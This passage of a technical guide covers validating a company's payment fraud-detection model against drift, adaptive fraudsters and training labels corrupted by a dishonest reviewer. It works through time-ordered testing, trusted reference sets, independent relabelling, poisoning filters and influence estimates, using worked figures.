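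Sethi and Kantardzic's method hides some information from the attacker. It ranks the features by importance and assigns them alternately to two models. The first model makes the decisions, and the second stays hidden. A fraudster can learn how to satisfy the first model by watching its decisions, but those decisions reveal nothing about the features in the second. If the two models disagree more than usual, the system obtains some labels to check whether accuracy has fallen, and retrains if it has. In their experiments on simulated attacks, the method needed labels for less than 6 percent of the data on average.

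They use a small example to explain why features should be hidden. Legitimate records have the values (1, 1) and malicious ones have (0, 0). If the visible model uses both values, a patient attacker eventually learns to send (1, 1), which no test on those two values can distinguish from a legitimate record. If the visible model uses only the first value, the attacker learns to set it to 1 but has no way to learn that the second matters. Many attacks will then be (1, 0), which the hidden model can recognise.

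At the distributor, the visible model might use invoice amounts, posting times and ledger accounts, while the hidden one uses approvers and the age of each vendor's bank account. Suppose the two normally disagree on 48 of 2,400 freight payments a month, with a standard deviation of 7. An alarm set at three standard deviations above normal would go off at 70 or more disagreements. Reviewers would still have to investigate each alarm, because consolidated invoicing could also cause one by changing the amounts but not the bank accounts. Each model also has to work well with only some of the features, which may reduce accuracy somewhat.

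The method is much less useful against training-data corruption. Both models learn from the same labels, so if a reviewer's false dismissals teach one model to ignore freight, they may teach the other to do the same, and the two will keep agreeing. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) concludes more generally that monitoring alone cannot resolve two cases. In the first, fraudsters imitate legitimate payments, so the inputs look normal while the model gets worse. In the second, someone corrupts the training data, and the evidence of harm is in the same labels that a team would normally use to check the model.

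An older copy of the model can help separate adaptation from a change in what the model has learned. A fraudster who has found a way around the flags in use before April should get past the old model too. Suppose the distributor scores all its April payments with its March model, at the same 1 percent quota, and the old model flags 55 freight payments where the new one flags 20. Most of the fall then comes from the retraining rather than from the carriers' behaviour in April. The new model could have learned to pass those payments either from honest consolidated invoices or from false records and dismissals.

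## Validation that catches stale patterns

The April retraining may not have been a mistake, even if it caused most of the fall in freight flags. If the lost flags were false alarms, the reviewers now have time for more useful flags. To find out, the team has to compare the old and retrained models' flags with correct verdicts. The usual checks are good at exposing a stale model, one that relies on patterns that no longer hold.

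### Testing on later payments

If the team holds back a random fifth of last year's payments for testing, those payments come from the same months as the training payments, so an outdated pattern works equally well in both and a stale model passes. A time-ordered test avoids this by training the model on earlier payments and testing it on later ones. The distributor can train on payments up to the end of March and test on April, May and June separately, which also shows how fast performance declines. Any step that learns from the data, such as choosing features or filling in missing values, must also use only payments up to the end of March.

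*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026) reports a test of this kind on IEEE-CIS, a public dataset of about 590,000 transactions. Ozechi trained an isolation forest on the earliest 60 percent and split the rest into four later windows. An isolation forest is an unsupervised model that repeatedly splits the data at random and gives higher scores to records that take fewer splits to isolate. Its F1 score fell from 0.27 in the first window to 0.20 in the fourth, and the area under its precision-recall curve fell by 46 percent. Fraud was also rarer in the fourth window, at 3.75 percent of transactions against 4.32, which tends to lower both measures even for an equally good model, but that difference is probably too small to explain a fall of nearly half.

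A random forest that Ozechi trained on the fraud labels from the same early period showed no significant loss in any window. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, found that 190 of 428 features in the IEEE-CIS data had shifted between the first half and the second, but performance did not fall consistently. Inputs can drift a lot without making a model stale, and one model can get worse on data where another does not, so the team has to test the model it uses.

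A time-ordered test measures false flags fairly directly because reviewers judge every flagged payment. It measures missed exceptions only among problems that someone found another way.

### Waiting for verdicts to mature

Mao, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features*, describe online sales systems in which manual reviews take minutes or hours, while cardholder disputes take weeks or months. The distributor also resolves some cases quickly and discovers others much later.

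Suppose the model caught 50 real problems among January's payments. By April, tips and audits have revealed 10 that it missed, so it appears to have caught 50 of 60, or 83 percent. By the middle of the next year, the number of known misses has risen to 40, and the figure is 50 of 90, or 56 percent. Testing too early makes missed problems look rarer than they are. It can also make false alarms look slightly more common than they are, because some flagged payments that were dismissed later turn out to be real problems.

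Months can be compared fairly only on verdicts of the same age. The model's results on April's payments after three months will look better than its results on January's after a year, even if it performed equally well on both. A fair test of the April retraining trains the model only on verdicts the team had at the end of March, since later ones would give it information it could not have had.

Billing schemes take a median of 14 months to detect, so the distributor can't wait for mature verdicts on April's payments before deciding about the model. But it can repeat its retraining procedure as of earlier dates. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) does this for loans issued from 2010 to 2018, one year at a time. In its rolling-retraining test, the model for 2015 learned only from loans from 2012 to 2014. Such a test gives several results,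 instead of one, on how well the procedure has worked in the past, but it can't show whether something went wrong in this year's training data.

### Comparing the old and retrained models

Both models can score all 50,000 April payments, which neither was trained on, with the same quota of 500 flags each. Comparing only each model's own alerts would be misleading because the top 1 percent of alerts changes when the model changes, as *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (2026) points out.

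Suppose both models flag the same 380 payments, and each flags another 120 that the other does not. Payments that both models flagged, or that neither flagged, cannot affect the difference in problems caught, so reviewers need to examine only the 240 disagreements. Reviewers should not know which model raised each flag. If they find 18 real problems among the old model's 120 flags and 12 among the new model's, the new model catches six fewer problems and raises six more false flags.

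If the models were equally good, each of the 30 problems would be equally likely to fall on either side, and a split at least as uneven as 18 to 12 would occur about 36 percent of the time. One month of these results is therefore too little evidence to reject the new model.

Even if the two models perform equally well overall, the new one could be worse on freight. In April, the old model flags 55 freight payments and the new one flags 20. If 15 payments are flagged by both, 40 are flagged only by the old model and 5 only by the new one. At the usual rate of one real problem in ten, the new model misses about four problems among those 40. Reviewing all 40 is probably the most useful check for the freight case, because the team can do it in a day or two.

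Explanations should be generated again after a model is retrained. Ozechi found that explanations made for an old model were still somewhat relevant to a retrained model's decisions, but were consistently less accurate than new ones. A reviewer should not rely on last quarter's stored explanation to judge why the new model flagged a payment.

### Sampling the unflagged payments

Comparing two models cannot reveal problems that both miss. To find those problems, the team needs a random sample of payments that the model did not flag.

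The retrained model leaves 49,500 April payments unflagged. Suppose the team draws 1,000 of them at random, investigates each one thoroughly, and finds two real problems. That is a rate of 0.2 percent, which suggests about 99 missed problems in the month. If the 500 flags contained 50 real problems, the estimated miss rate, the share of all real problems that the model failed to flag, is

$$\frac{99}{99+50}\approx 66\%$$

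However, two is a very small count. An exact 95 percent confidence interval for the problem rate among unflagged payments is 0.024 to 0.72 percent, or about 12 to 357 missed problems. The miss rate could therefore be from 19 to 88 percent.

A sample of 10,000 that contained 20 problems would narrow the range to between 55 and 75 percent, but the reviewers would need 20 months to check it at their present pace. Spreading a sample of 1,000 over ten months, at 100 payments a month, is more realistic, but the estimate would then cover several versions of the model, because the distributor retrains every quarter. The smaller sample could also miss the problems entirely. If 0.3 percent of unflagged payments were bad, about 150 a month, a sample of 1,000 would still contain none of them 5 percent of the time.

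Random sampling is also a poor way to find a small drop in detection within one group. If the new model misses four real problems among its 2,380 unflagged freight payments, a random sample of 300 has only a 42 percent chance of including any of them. Reviewing the 40 flags that only the old model raised would find all four. But the sample can turn up kinds of fraud that neither model has ever flagged, which no other check here can do. It contains no flagged payments, so it can't reveal false flags.

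### Choosing a repair

If the model still ranks payments well but sends reviewers too many or too few, moving the threshold is enough. Under the distributor's quota, this means changing the number of reviews. The team can check the payments ranked 501 to 700. If these contain real problems almost as often as the top 500, more reviews are probably worth paying for.

Recalibration adjusts the scores to match observed frequencies, for example when only 5 percent of the payments with an estimated risk of 10 percent turn out to be bad. If the adjustment keeps the payments in the same order, the top 500 stay the same, so recalibration cannot catch a freight problem that the ranking missed. It matters if the firm ranks payments by expected loss, because it can then change their order. A \$10,000 payment with a 4 percent risk has an expected loss of \$400 and ranks ahead of a \$2,000 payment with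 a 15 percent risk, which has an expected loss of \$300. If recalibration corrects the risks to 2 and 12 percent, the expected losses become \$200 and \$240, and the order reverses.

Retraining is the right fix when the model's ranking has worsened because the relation between features and verdicts has changed. It won't help if the features lack the necessary information. A consolidated invoice for 40 shipments and an inflated invoice for 10 can have the same carrier, date and amount. The model can't separate them until it has a feature such as cost per shipment.

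Some features can adapt without retraining. Mao and colleagues give their model running fraud rates for entities such as products. They calculate each rate over a short recent period, which reacts faster, and a longer one, which is more reliable. They report that this model performed better in production than a static model built on the same data. But the running rates depend on verdicts. If the distributor used these rates for carriers, a reviewer who wrongly dismissed a carrier's alerts would lower that carrier's recorded risk immediately, before the next retraining.

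Dasari simulated three rules for deciding when to retrain a model, with a limited number of retrainings. One followed a fixed schedule, another retrained when recent errors passed a limit, and the third retrained when the ADWIN drift detector, which monitored the error rate, signaled a change. When the model stayed frozen between retrainings, the fixed schedule gave accuracy about 9 to 16 percentage points higher than the reactive rules after abrupt or gradual drift in synthetic data. The error-limit rule used most of its retrainings on noise before the drift began, and the detector missed gradual drift. The reactive rules did better only when old patterns recurred. With a simple linear model that updated after every record, the choice of rule made no practical difference.

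Because fraud is rare, the drift detector used up all its retrainings on false alarms in 51 of 54 settings on the IEEE-CIS data, and Dasari left that dataset out of the main experiments. Dasari also assumed that correct labels arrive at once. A year's delay would probably do the most harm to rules that react to errors, so the results give some support to a fixed schedule like the distributor's.

### Short and long training windows

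At the end of March, two of the three months in a three-month training window would contain consolidated freight invoices, compared with two of twelve in the current window. The model would learn the new billing pattern faster, but it would have about 150 confirmed problems to learn from instead of 600, and about 18 in freight instead of 72. The shorter window would also have the least mature labels and no examples of most seasonal payments, and it would give a burst of false records more weight.

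According to *The Window Dilemma* (2026), the effect of retraining depends on when the training window starts and ends, and better performance afterwards does not prove that drift occurred. A different window may contain more useful examples. The team can test this by training separate models on the 3, 6, 12 and 24 months before a fixed date, then scoring the same later payments with each model.

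Training on the newest data does not always produce the best model. Ozechi trained four more isolation forests, one on each later window, and the forest from the third window had the highest F1 score in both the first and fourth windows. Across the windows, retraining raised F1 by 6.4 to 9.5 percent over the original model, but the retrained models' scores also fell over time. These gains may be overstated because some of the tests scored a model on its own training window or on an earlier one, before the data used to train it existed.

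### Five ways to train on city payments

A longer window keeps old patterns available but makes each retraining larger. Hemati and colleagues also tested several compromises in their study of closing city departments. From 238,894 payments in Philadelphia and 399,158 in Chicago, they drew 10,000 at random from each of the ten busiest departments in each city. The ten periods are therefore artificial, and their order does not reflect real dates.

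Besides training on the last period alone or on all ten together, they tried sequential fine-tuning, which continues training the previous period's model on data from the new one. This saves time, but the network can overwrite what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) tries to prevent this by penalising changes to important weights. If $\tilde\theta_k$ is the old value of weight $k$ and $F_k$ measures its importance for the earlier data, training minimises

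$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_k F_k(\theta_k-\tilde\theta_k)^2$$

where $L_{\text{new}}$ is the error on the new period and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The fifth method, replay, keeps up to 500 old payments, divided equally among past periods, and mixes them into the new training data.

In the discontinued-operations scenario, one department's payments declined steadily, declined exponentially or stopped at once. The table gives the closing department's average reconstruction error minus that of the other department with the highest error. A positive number means the closing department's ordinary payments look the most suspicious, which would lead to false flags.

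| Training method | Philadelphia: steady | Philadelphia: exponential | Philadelphia: sudden | Chicago: steady | Chicago: exponential | Chicago: sudden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last period only | 1.45 | 1.40 | 1.45 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| All periods | −1.36 | −1.36 | −1.36 | −0.96 | −0.96 | −0.96 |
| Sequential fine-tuning | 0.56 | 1.39 | 1.82 | 0.78 | 1.71 | 1.35 |
| EWC | 0.91 | 1.31 | 2.03 | 1.18 | 1.12 | 1.10 |
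| Replay | −1.08 | 0.02 | 0.02 | −0.05 | −0.50 | −0.19 |

Training on all periods did best every time, and replay came second. The model trained on all periods has identical results across the three kinds of closure, which suggests that Hemati and colleagues trained it only once per city. Replay's result of −0.05 for a steady decline in Chicago is not reliable, because it varied widely between five training runs, with a standard deviation of 1.5.

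EWC did worse than plain fine-tuning in three of the six cases. By contrast, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Loke, Quadri and colleagues, 2025) found that EWC greatly reduced forgetting on two sets of altered images of handwritten digits. Success on image benchmarks is evidently not enough reason to choose EWC for payments.

The anomalous-postings scenario combined a department's steady closure with planted anomalies. A good model gives the anomalies much higher errors than the department's ordinary payments. In Philadelphia, replay gave local anomalies an average error of 47.69, against 2.24 for the closing department, compared with 34.10 against 3.87 for fine-tuning and 29.97 against 4.25 for EWC. Replay also had the widest gap in Chicago, at 22.23 against 2.26. Global anomalies were harder to separate in Chicago, where fine-tuning gave them an average error of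 3.93, not much above the closing department's 3.01.

Hemati and colleagues claim that methods that carry knowledge forward outperform retraining on all the data. Their results support this for replay on local anomalies, but not for the closing department. They measured errors, not the number of flags a reviewer would receive. The distributor has only 600,000 payments a year, so retraining on all of them is probably practical. Replay is more useful where full retraining takes too long.

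### What US bank regulators expect

*Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 26-2, covers many of these checks. The Federal Reserve issued it on 17 April 2026 with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). It replaced SR 11-7, the general guidance from 2011, and a 2021 statement on models that banks use to comply with anti-money-laundering rules. The distributor is not a bank, but its validator can use the guidance as a benchmark.

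Under SR 26-2, validation normally takes place before a model's first use. It includes a review of the model's design and data, which may involve comparing the model with others. Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what actually happened. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still works as products, clients and markets change. If performance falls outside the bank's limits, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. The agencies list time-ordered ("out-of-time") testing as one option during development. They also call for "effective challenge", in which independent experts examine the model and have enough authority to get it changed.

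The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than \$30 billion in assets, and to smaller ones with significant exposure to model risk. The guidance does not cover simple arithmetic, fixed rules with no statistical basis, or generative and agentic AI. It would cover an autoencoder but not a bank's rule that flags every payment over \$10,000.

SR 26-2 is not binding, and the agencies state that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) more cautiously limits this to non-compliance "alone". The difference is small in practice because a footnote in SR 26-2 allows supervisors to act if poor model risk management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice.

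The guidance does not mention data poisoning or any other deliberate corruption. It calls for a critical assessment of data quality and inputs, which a careful validator could extend to checks for tampering. Its example of a conflict of interest concerns the people who develop and validate models, not the reviewers who supply the labels.

Regulators are aware of the risk. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), a law firm's summary, quotes an OCC risk report that lists "data poisoning issues" among the challenges of more advanced AI. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), its own notice of the April guidance, announces a plan to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI.

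In November the OCC (2026) issued a framework for its examiners on "Super Intelligence", its new term for AI. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), another law firm's summary, lists data lineage and the integrity of data and models among the framework's topics, but adds that the framework creates no enforceable requirements. The framework is aimed mainly at generative and agentic systems. The OCC still applies the April principles, which do not mention poisoning, to other models, including most of those that flag exceptions.

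### When the test labels come from the same reviewer

All these checks assume that the verdicts are honest. Suppose a quarter's freight payments include 18 real problems. The old model flags 165 payments and catches all 18. The retrained model flags 60 and catches eight. It misses the other ten because of a dishonest reviewer's earlier dismissals, and the same reviewer now dismisses those ten in the test as well.

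| Freight results | Old model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 165 | 60 |
| Problems caught, by recorded verdicts | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Share of flags confirmed, by recorded verdicts | 4.8% | 13.3% |
| Problems actually caught | 18 of 18 | 8 of 18 |

The retrained model misses more than half of the problems, but when measured against the recorded verdicts, it appears to catch every one and waste much less of the reviewers' time. A validator who followed every step correctly would therefore have good reason to approve it.

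Validating on later payments does not help if the same reviewer judges them. Waiting helps only if a tip or an audit contradicts a dismissal, but a dismissal usually closes the case. The 40 freight flags that only the old model raises each month would expose the blind spot, but not if the reviewer who created it also judges them. The random sample has the same weakness. Outcomes analysis fails too, because it uses the reviewer's disposition in place of the real-world outcome. To detect the corruption, the team needs verdicts from people the reviewer cannot influence, such as the verdicts in a trusted reference set.

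## Validation that catches corrupted training data

A dishonest reviewer's verdicts can make a bad model look good, so a team looking for corruption needs evidence that the reviewer did not produce. The six checks below can supply it. The first takes the least work and uses the records that companies delete soonest.

| Check | Corruption it catches | Corruption it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Verify provenance and access logs | Edits to stored records, and labels that no reviewer entered | False invoices and false verdicts that came through normal channels |
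| Compare training snapshots | Changes to old records between two retrainings | Records that were false from their first day |
| Test on the trusted reference set | Blind spots for the kinds of problem in the set | Blind spots for anything else, including most hidden triggers |
| Submit known test exceptions | Blind spots in the model, and wrong dismissals happening now | Wrong dismissals in the past, and a reviewer who recognises the tests |
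| Relabel a sample independently | False verdicts, including those of authorised reviewers | False invoices with convincing documents |
| Retrain without suspect sources | Harm from a source the team already suspects | Harm from a source nobody suspects |

### Provenance and access logs

The team first copies the logs to a place where nobody under investigation can change them, then traces every training record to its origin. Each payment should match the records in the payment system and the bank statement, and each label should match a disposition that a named reviewer entered. Software can do this matching for all 600,000 payments, so the team doesn't need a sample.

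Every record in the training table should match the disposition system, and every confirmed problem in the disposition system should appear in the training table, because deleting a confirmed problem does the same damage as dismissing it. Suppose the disposition system holds 600 confirmed problems for the year and the training table holds 588. Every record in the table may be correct, but someone still has to explain why 12 are missing.

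The access logs show who could write to the payment file, the disposition system and the training table, and who did. Any change made outside the scheduled data loads is worth questioning, and so is any change from a shared account, because the account doesn't identify who made it.

If the logs are intact and all 400 freight dismissals match log entries by the same reviewer, the dismissals probably weren't altered later, though the reviewer could still have entered dishonest verdicts.

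### Comparing training snapshots

A snapshot is a saved copy of the training data exactly as the model used it. The distributor's January retraining used payments from January to December, and its April retraining used payments from April to March. The two snapshots therefore share nine months of payments, about 450,000 records, which should be identical except for late verdicts and documented corrections.

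The quickest way to compare two versions of the training data is to give each record a hash, a short code calculated from the record's contents that changes if any value changes. The team stores the hashes where the people who manage the data can't edit them. Suppose 130 records differ between versions. Ninety have verdicts that arrived late, and 34 belong to a documented change in vendor codes. The other six changed from "confirmed problem" to "dismissed" with no matching entry in the disposition system.

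If all six records are freight, they make up 11 percent of the roughly 54 confirmed freight problems in those nine months, despite being a tiny share of the 450,000 records overall.

The newest three months of data have no earlier snapshot, so the team can compare them only with the source systems. If the reviewer dismissed an alert on the day it arrived, its label is the same in every snapshot.

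### Building a trusted reference set

The trusted reference set holds records that have independently verified labels and are never used to train the model. Testing the retrained model on these records does not rely on the ordinary reviewers.

To validate the model, the distributor needs a random sample of payments to measure false flags and a separate collection of known problems to measure missed ones. A random sample alone would contain too few problems, because almost every payment is legitimate. The known problems should come partly from tips and audits. If they all come from the model's own flags, the collection will mostly contain the kinds of problem the model already finds.

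Freight produces about 72 real problems a year, so keeping 12 of them out of training each year removes one training example in six. After two years, the held-out set would contain 24 real freight problems. The team could add 16 constructed ones by altering copies of verified invoices, for example by raising the charge above the contract rate. Constructed problems are less convincing than real ones, so it makes sense to report results for the two groups separately.

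People outside the payables team should verify the labels against contracts, delivery records and bank statements, without seeing the original decision. Proving that a transaction is legitimate is harder than confirming a problem, and some frauds surface only after a year, so reviewers should check "legitimate" labels again later.

To test a model, the team scores each reference record and checks whether it ranks above the month's 500th-ranked payment, which would have sent it to a reviewer. Suppose the old model would flag 34 of the 40 freight problems and the retrained model 18. Only the old model flags 17 of them, and only the new model flags one. If the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 7,000 tests.

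This test could easily miss a blind spot for one carrier. If that carrier supplied only one of the 40 problems, the count would fall from 34 to 33, too small a drop to be meaningful. The set should include several problems for each large carrier and for any vendor under suspicion.

### Protecting the set and keeping it current

A reviewer who knows which invoices are in the validation set can judge those honestly and lie about the rest. Someone outside both payables and data engineering, such as internal audit, should therefore hold the set, and model developers should see only total results. Even then, a team that tries 20 versions of a model and keeps the one with the best result has partly fitted its choice to the set. One remedy is to withhold half of the records until the final decision.

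The set also goes out of date. If all its freight invoices are from before February, it can't test whether the model handles consolidated invoices. Some of its labels may no longer be right for current payments, since a large freight invoice that deserved a flag before February may be routine now. Each label needs a note of the contract and billing terms under which it was correct.

Internal audit could keep a set of 1,000 records and replace the 125 oldest each quarter, so that each record stays for two years. It would draw most of the new records at random and add some from any documented business change. It would archive the retired records, because an old record may still be the only example of a seasonal payment.

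Refreshing the validation set gives a corrupt insider another chance to tamper with it, so the team should report results separately by the quarter in which records were added. If the retrained model does well on the newest group and badly on the older ones, the business may have changed, or the new group's labels may be false. Checking those labels against their source documents can show which.

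### Submitting known test exceptions

A reference set tests only the model. To test the reviewer as well, internal audit can create an invoice with a known problem, submit it through the normal process and block the payment. A sealed list records which invoices are tests.

Suppose audit submits 20 inflated freight invoices in one month. The retrained model flags six, while the old model, run separately on the same 20, flags 16, which suggests that the retrained model has a blind spot. Five of the six flagged invoices go to the same reviewer, who dismisses them all. An honest reviewer who misses 20 percent of such problems would miss five in a row about once in 3,000 times. The reviewer may be dishonest or badly trained, but the dismissals are wrong either way.

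The test invoices must look ordinary apart from the planted problem. A new vendor with no history, or a sudden rise in freight exceptions, could alert a dishonest reviewer to the test. A few tests a month are probably safer than 20 at once, although a clear result then takes longer.

Someone also has to remove every test from the data before the next retraining. In the example, the model did not flag 14 of the 20 test invoices, so the distributor's default rule would label those inflated invoices legitimate, and retraining on them would make the model accept more like them. Tests that use a real carrier's name can also distort that carrier's payment averages. The team can avoid this by scoring such invoices on a separate copy of the system, but that does not test the reviewer.

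### How many labels to check

Independent relabelling is the only one of the six checks that examines past verdicts directly. If a share $p$ of the labels is false, the chance that $n$ random records include at least one false label is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

For a 95 percent chance, the team needs

$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

If 2 percent of the labels are false, a reviewer would need to check 149 randomly chosen records to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false label. If 0.1 percent are false, the reviewer would need to check 2,995, which would take six months at the distributor's present rate of 500 reviews a month.

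These figures treat each draw as independent, but a small population needs fewer draws. If eight of the 400 freight dismissals are false, which is also 2 percent, a sample of 124 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. A sample with no false labels doesn't prove that all the labels are correct. After 149 correct labels, the team can reasonably say that the false share is probably below 2 percent, but 2 percent of the distributor's 6,000 annual dispositions would still be 120 false labels.

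The choice of records to sample from matters more than the formula. Suppose 40 of the 400 dismissals, or 10 percent, are false. The team would need to draw only 29 of the 400 at random to have a 95 percent chance of finding a false one. If it sampled from all 600,000 payments in the training window instead, it would need about 45,000 draws for the same chance of finding one of those 40.

### Why influential dismissals should come first

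A dismissal is influential if removing it from training would change the model's scores a lot. A false label with almost no influence does little harm, and someone who wants to create a blind spot has good reason to falsify influential labels. Relabelling the most influential dismissals first is therefore likely to find more of the harmful false labels.

Suppose 20 of the 40 false dismissals are among the 50 most influential. If the new verdicts are correct, relabelling those 50 would find all 20, while relabelling a random 50 from the full 400 would find about five.

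The team can't estimate the overall rate of false dismissals from the chosen 50 records alone, because it picked them for their influence. It can also review a random sample of the other 350. If 70 random records include four false labels, the estimate for the 350 is 20. Adding the 20 false labels found among the chosen 50 gives an estimate of 40 for all 400, after 120 reviews. The team could relabel all 400 within a month, which is probably worthwhile once a single reviewer is under suspicion. Combining influential records with a random sample is more useful for the thousands of other dispositions.

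A label with high influence can still be correct. For example, the most influential dismissals may be the ones from which the model learned to recognize legitimate consolidated invoices.

### When the second reviewer is wrong

The calculations so far assume that the second reviewer never makes a mistake. If the reviewer recognises only 80 percent of false dismissals, the chance of finding one in a single draw falls from 2 percent to 1.6 percent, and the required sample rises from 149 to 186. At a false share of 0.1 percent, the required sample rises from 2,995 to 3,744.

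It is a bigger problem if the second reviewer also overturns correct dismissals. Suppose this happens to 3 percent of them. If 2 percent of 149 dismissals are false, the second reviewer would on average catch 2.4 of the three false ones and wrongly overturn 4.4 correct ones. Most of the first reviewer's apparent errors would then be the second reviewer's mistakes.

If the team knows both error rates, it can correct the total. Let $q$ be the share of dismissals that the second reviewer overturns, $s$ the share of false dismissals that this person recognises, and $f$ the share of correct ones that this person wrongly overturns. The estimated false share is

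$$\hat p=\frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

With 43 of the 400 dismissals overturned, $q$ is 10.75 percent, and the estimated share of false dismissals is $(0.1075-0.03)/(0.80-0.03)$, or about 10 percent. That is about 40 false dismissals, of which the second reviewer would have found about 32. The formula corrects the total but doesn't identify which verdicts are wrong, so a third person should decide the disputed cases using outside documents.

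The team can measure $s$ and $f$ by mixing in records with known answers from the reference set. It should also mix in other reviewers' dismissals and hide who made each one. If the second reviewer overturns 11 percent of the suspected reviewer's verdicts and 10 percent of everyone else's, the problem lies in freight review in general. If two second reviewers each miss 20 percent of false dismissals and their errors are independent, only 4 percent will get past both. In practice the share may be higher, because the same misleading invoice may fool both reviewers.

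Relabelling can also miss corrupted data. If a carrier invented the shipment and forged the delivery record, an honest second reviewer may also dismiss the alert. Calling the warehouse to confirm the shipment helps more than rereading the same file.

### Retraining without the 400 dismissals

The team now retrains the April model without the 400 dismissed payments and changes nothing else. It has to remove the payments as well as their verdicts, because otherwise the default rule will label them legitimate again, and a model that trains on all payments will learn the same thing as before.

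| Model scoring the April payments | Freight flags |
|---|---|
| Flags per month before the retraining | 60 |
| April model, trained with the 400 dismissals | 20 |
| April model, retrained without them | 45 |

Freight flags rise from 20 to 45, so the dismissals account for 25 of the 40 lost flags in this comparison. The other 15 remain unexplained. This split might differ if the team removed the consolidated invoices first, because the model may have learned from the invoices and the dismissals together.

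This result shows that the dismissals influenced the model, but not that they were false. Honest dismissals should also lower the number of flags, since one reason to record them is to teach the model to stop raising false alarms. All 25 recovered flags could be false alarms, in which case removing the dismissals has made the model worse. Independent relabelling is needed to determine whether the dismissals were correct.

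The team can repeat each retraining with several random settings to check that the 25 flags are not ordinary variation between runs. It can also test whether removing other reviewers' freight dismissals has the same effect. Those reviewers made about 250 in the year, assuming 72 of the 720 flags were confirmed problems, so a fair comparison removes 200 of theirs in one run and 200 of the suspected reviewer's in another. If both runs recover about the same number of flags, the suspected reviewer's verdicts have no unusual effect.

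After relabelling, the team can put the correct dismissals back, change the false ones to confirmed problems and retrain again. This is better than leaving out all 400 because the model still learns from the honest verdicts.

### Filtering out unusual training records

A team may also want a filter that removes suspicious records before every retraining. Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018), in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, built one from a small trusted dataset. Their method has four steps:

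1. Split the trusted records by label.
2. For each label, train a detector that measures how far a record lies from trusted records with that label. One version uses the distance to the fifth-nearest trusted record.
3. Set a threshold that most trusted records pass, such as 99 percent of them.
4. Remove any new training record whose distance exceeds the threshold for its label.

They tested the filter on the Spambase email collection, with 200 emails for training and another 200 for the filter, and on images of handwritten ones and sevens, with 800 for each purpose. The attacker knew the model and its training data, and added the records chosen to raise the model's error most. The table gives the share of test records that a simple linear model got wrong.

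| Training data | Emails | Digits |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, no filter | 11.2% | 3.7% |
| 20 percent poisoning, no filter | 19.5% | 39.1% |
| 20 percent poisoning, with the better filters | 11.1–12.0% | about 7% |

Four of the five detectors did about equally well on the emails, and the fifth left an error of about 13.7 percent. These results are less impressive than they look because the attack was easy to spot. It did not require the added records to look normal, so most of them ended up far from the real data.

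Changing labels on real records was a harder test. With 20 percent of the email labels changed at random, the filter reduced the error from 18.0 to 14.9 percent, removing less than half of the error the changes had added. Another method, designed for wrong labels, did worse on those emails than no defence. Paudice and colleagues conclude that attackers face a trade-off between doing damage and avoiding detection.

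The filter measures a record's distance from trusted records, and altering the label doesn't change that distance. Suppose a freight filter compares only invoice amounts and allows a distance of \$400 from the nearest trusted legitimate invoice. A false \$12,000 invoice passes if the trusted set contains a genuine one for \$11,800. A genuine consolidated invoice for \$30,000 fails if the largest trusted one is \$20,000. The filter would then keep the false record and delete the one the model needs. More features would help only if the false record differed from genuine ones in at least one of them. For the same reason, filtering did little in Paladini and colleagues' bank tests.

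*Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) of more than 100 papers, explains that such filters rely on the idea that a poisoned record must differ from the others to affect training. That holds for one extreme record but is less convincing for 400 ordinary ones that all push the model in the same direction. The survey also covers "clean-label" attacks on image models, in which every altered picture still has the label a human would give it. Relabelling can't catch these either, because a second reviewer would agree with the label.

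At a 99 percent threshold, the distributor should also expect the filter to remove about 1 percent of honest payments, or 6,000 a year. Many of these would be rare payments, which an anomaly detector tends to flag wrongly. It is safer to have a person review the filtered records than to delete them automatically. Any trusted records used to train the filter should be separate from those used later to test the model.

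### Influence estimates and harmful batches

The most direct way to find a harmful record is to retrain without it and see whether the model improves. Paudice and colleagues describe a 2008 spam-filter defence by Nelson and colleagues that did this and discarded examples that lowered performance. At ten minutes per retraining, testing the distributor's 600,000 payments one at a time would take more than 11 years. Paudice and colleagues also say the method can overfit when there are few records relative to the number of features.

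Influence functions, which Koh and Liang applied to this problem in 2017, estimate the same effect without retraining. If $L$ is the model's error on a record, $n$ is the number of training records and $z$ is the one to remove, the change in error on a test record is approximately

$$\Delta\approx\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(z_{\text{test}})^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

Here $\nabla L$ measures how the error changes with small changes in the model's weights, and $H$ describes how sharply the average training error curves around its lowest point. A negative $\Delta$ means the model would do better on the test record without $z$. The test records have to come from the trusted reference set, because if they carry the dishonest reviewer's labels, the false dismissals will appear helpful.

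The formula works only for models whose error changes smoothly with their weights, such as logistic regression. Random forests and boosted trees, which are common in fraud detection, need an adapted method or actual retraining.

Single-record estimates can also miss a group of records that each have a small effect. The 400 dismissals together account for 25 flags, an average of one-sixteenth of a flag each, so they may all go unnoticed in a ranking of 600,000 records. Testing batches grouped by reviewer, vendor or data supplier is often more useful. The team trains the model with and without each batch, tests both versions on the reference set, and holds back any batch that causes too many misses.

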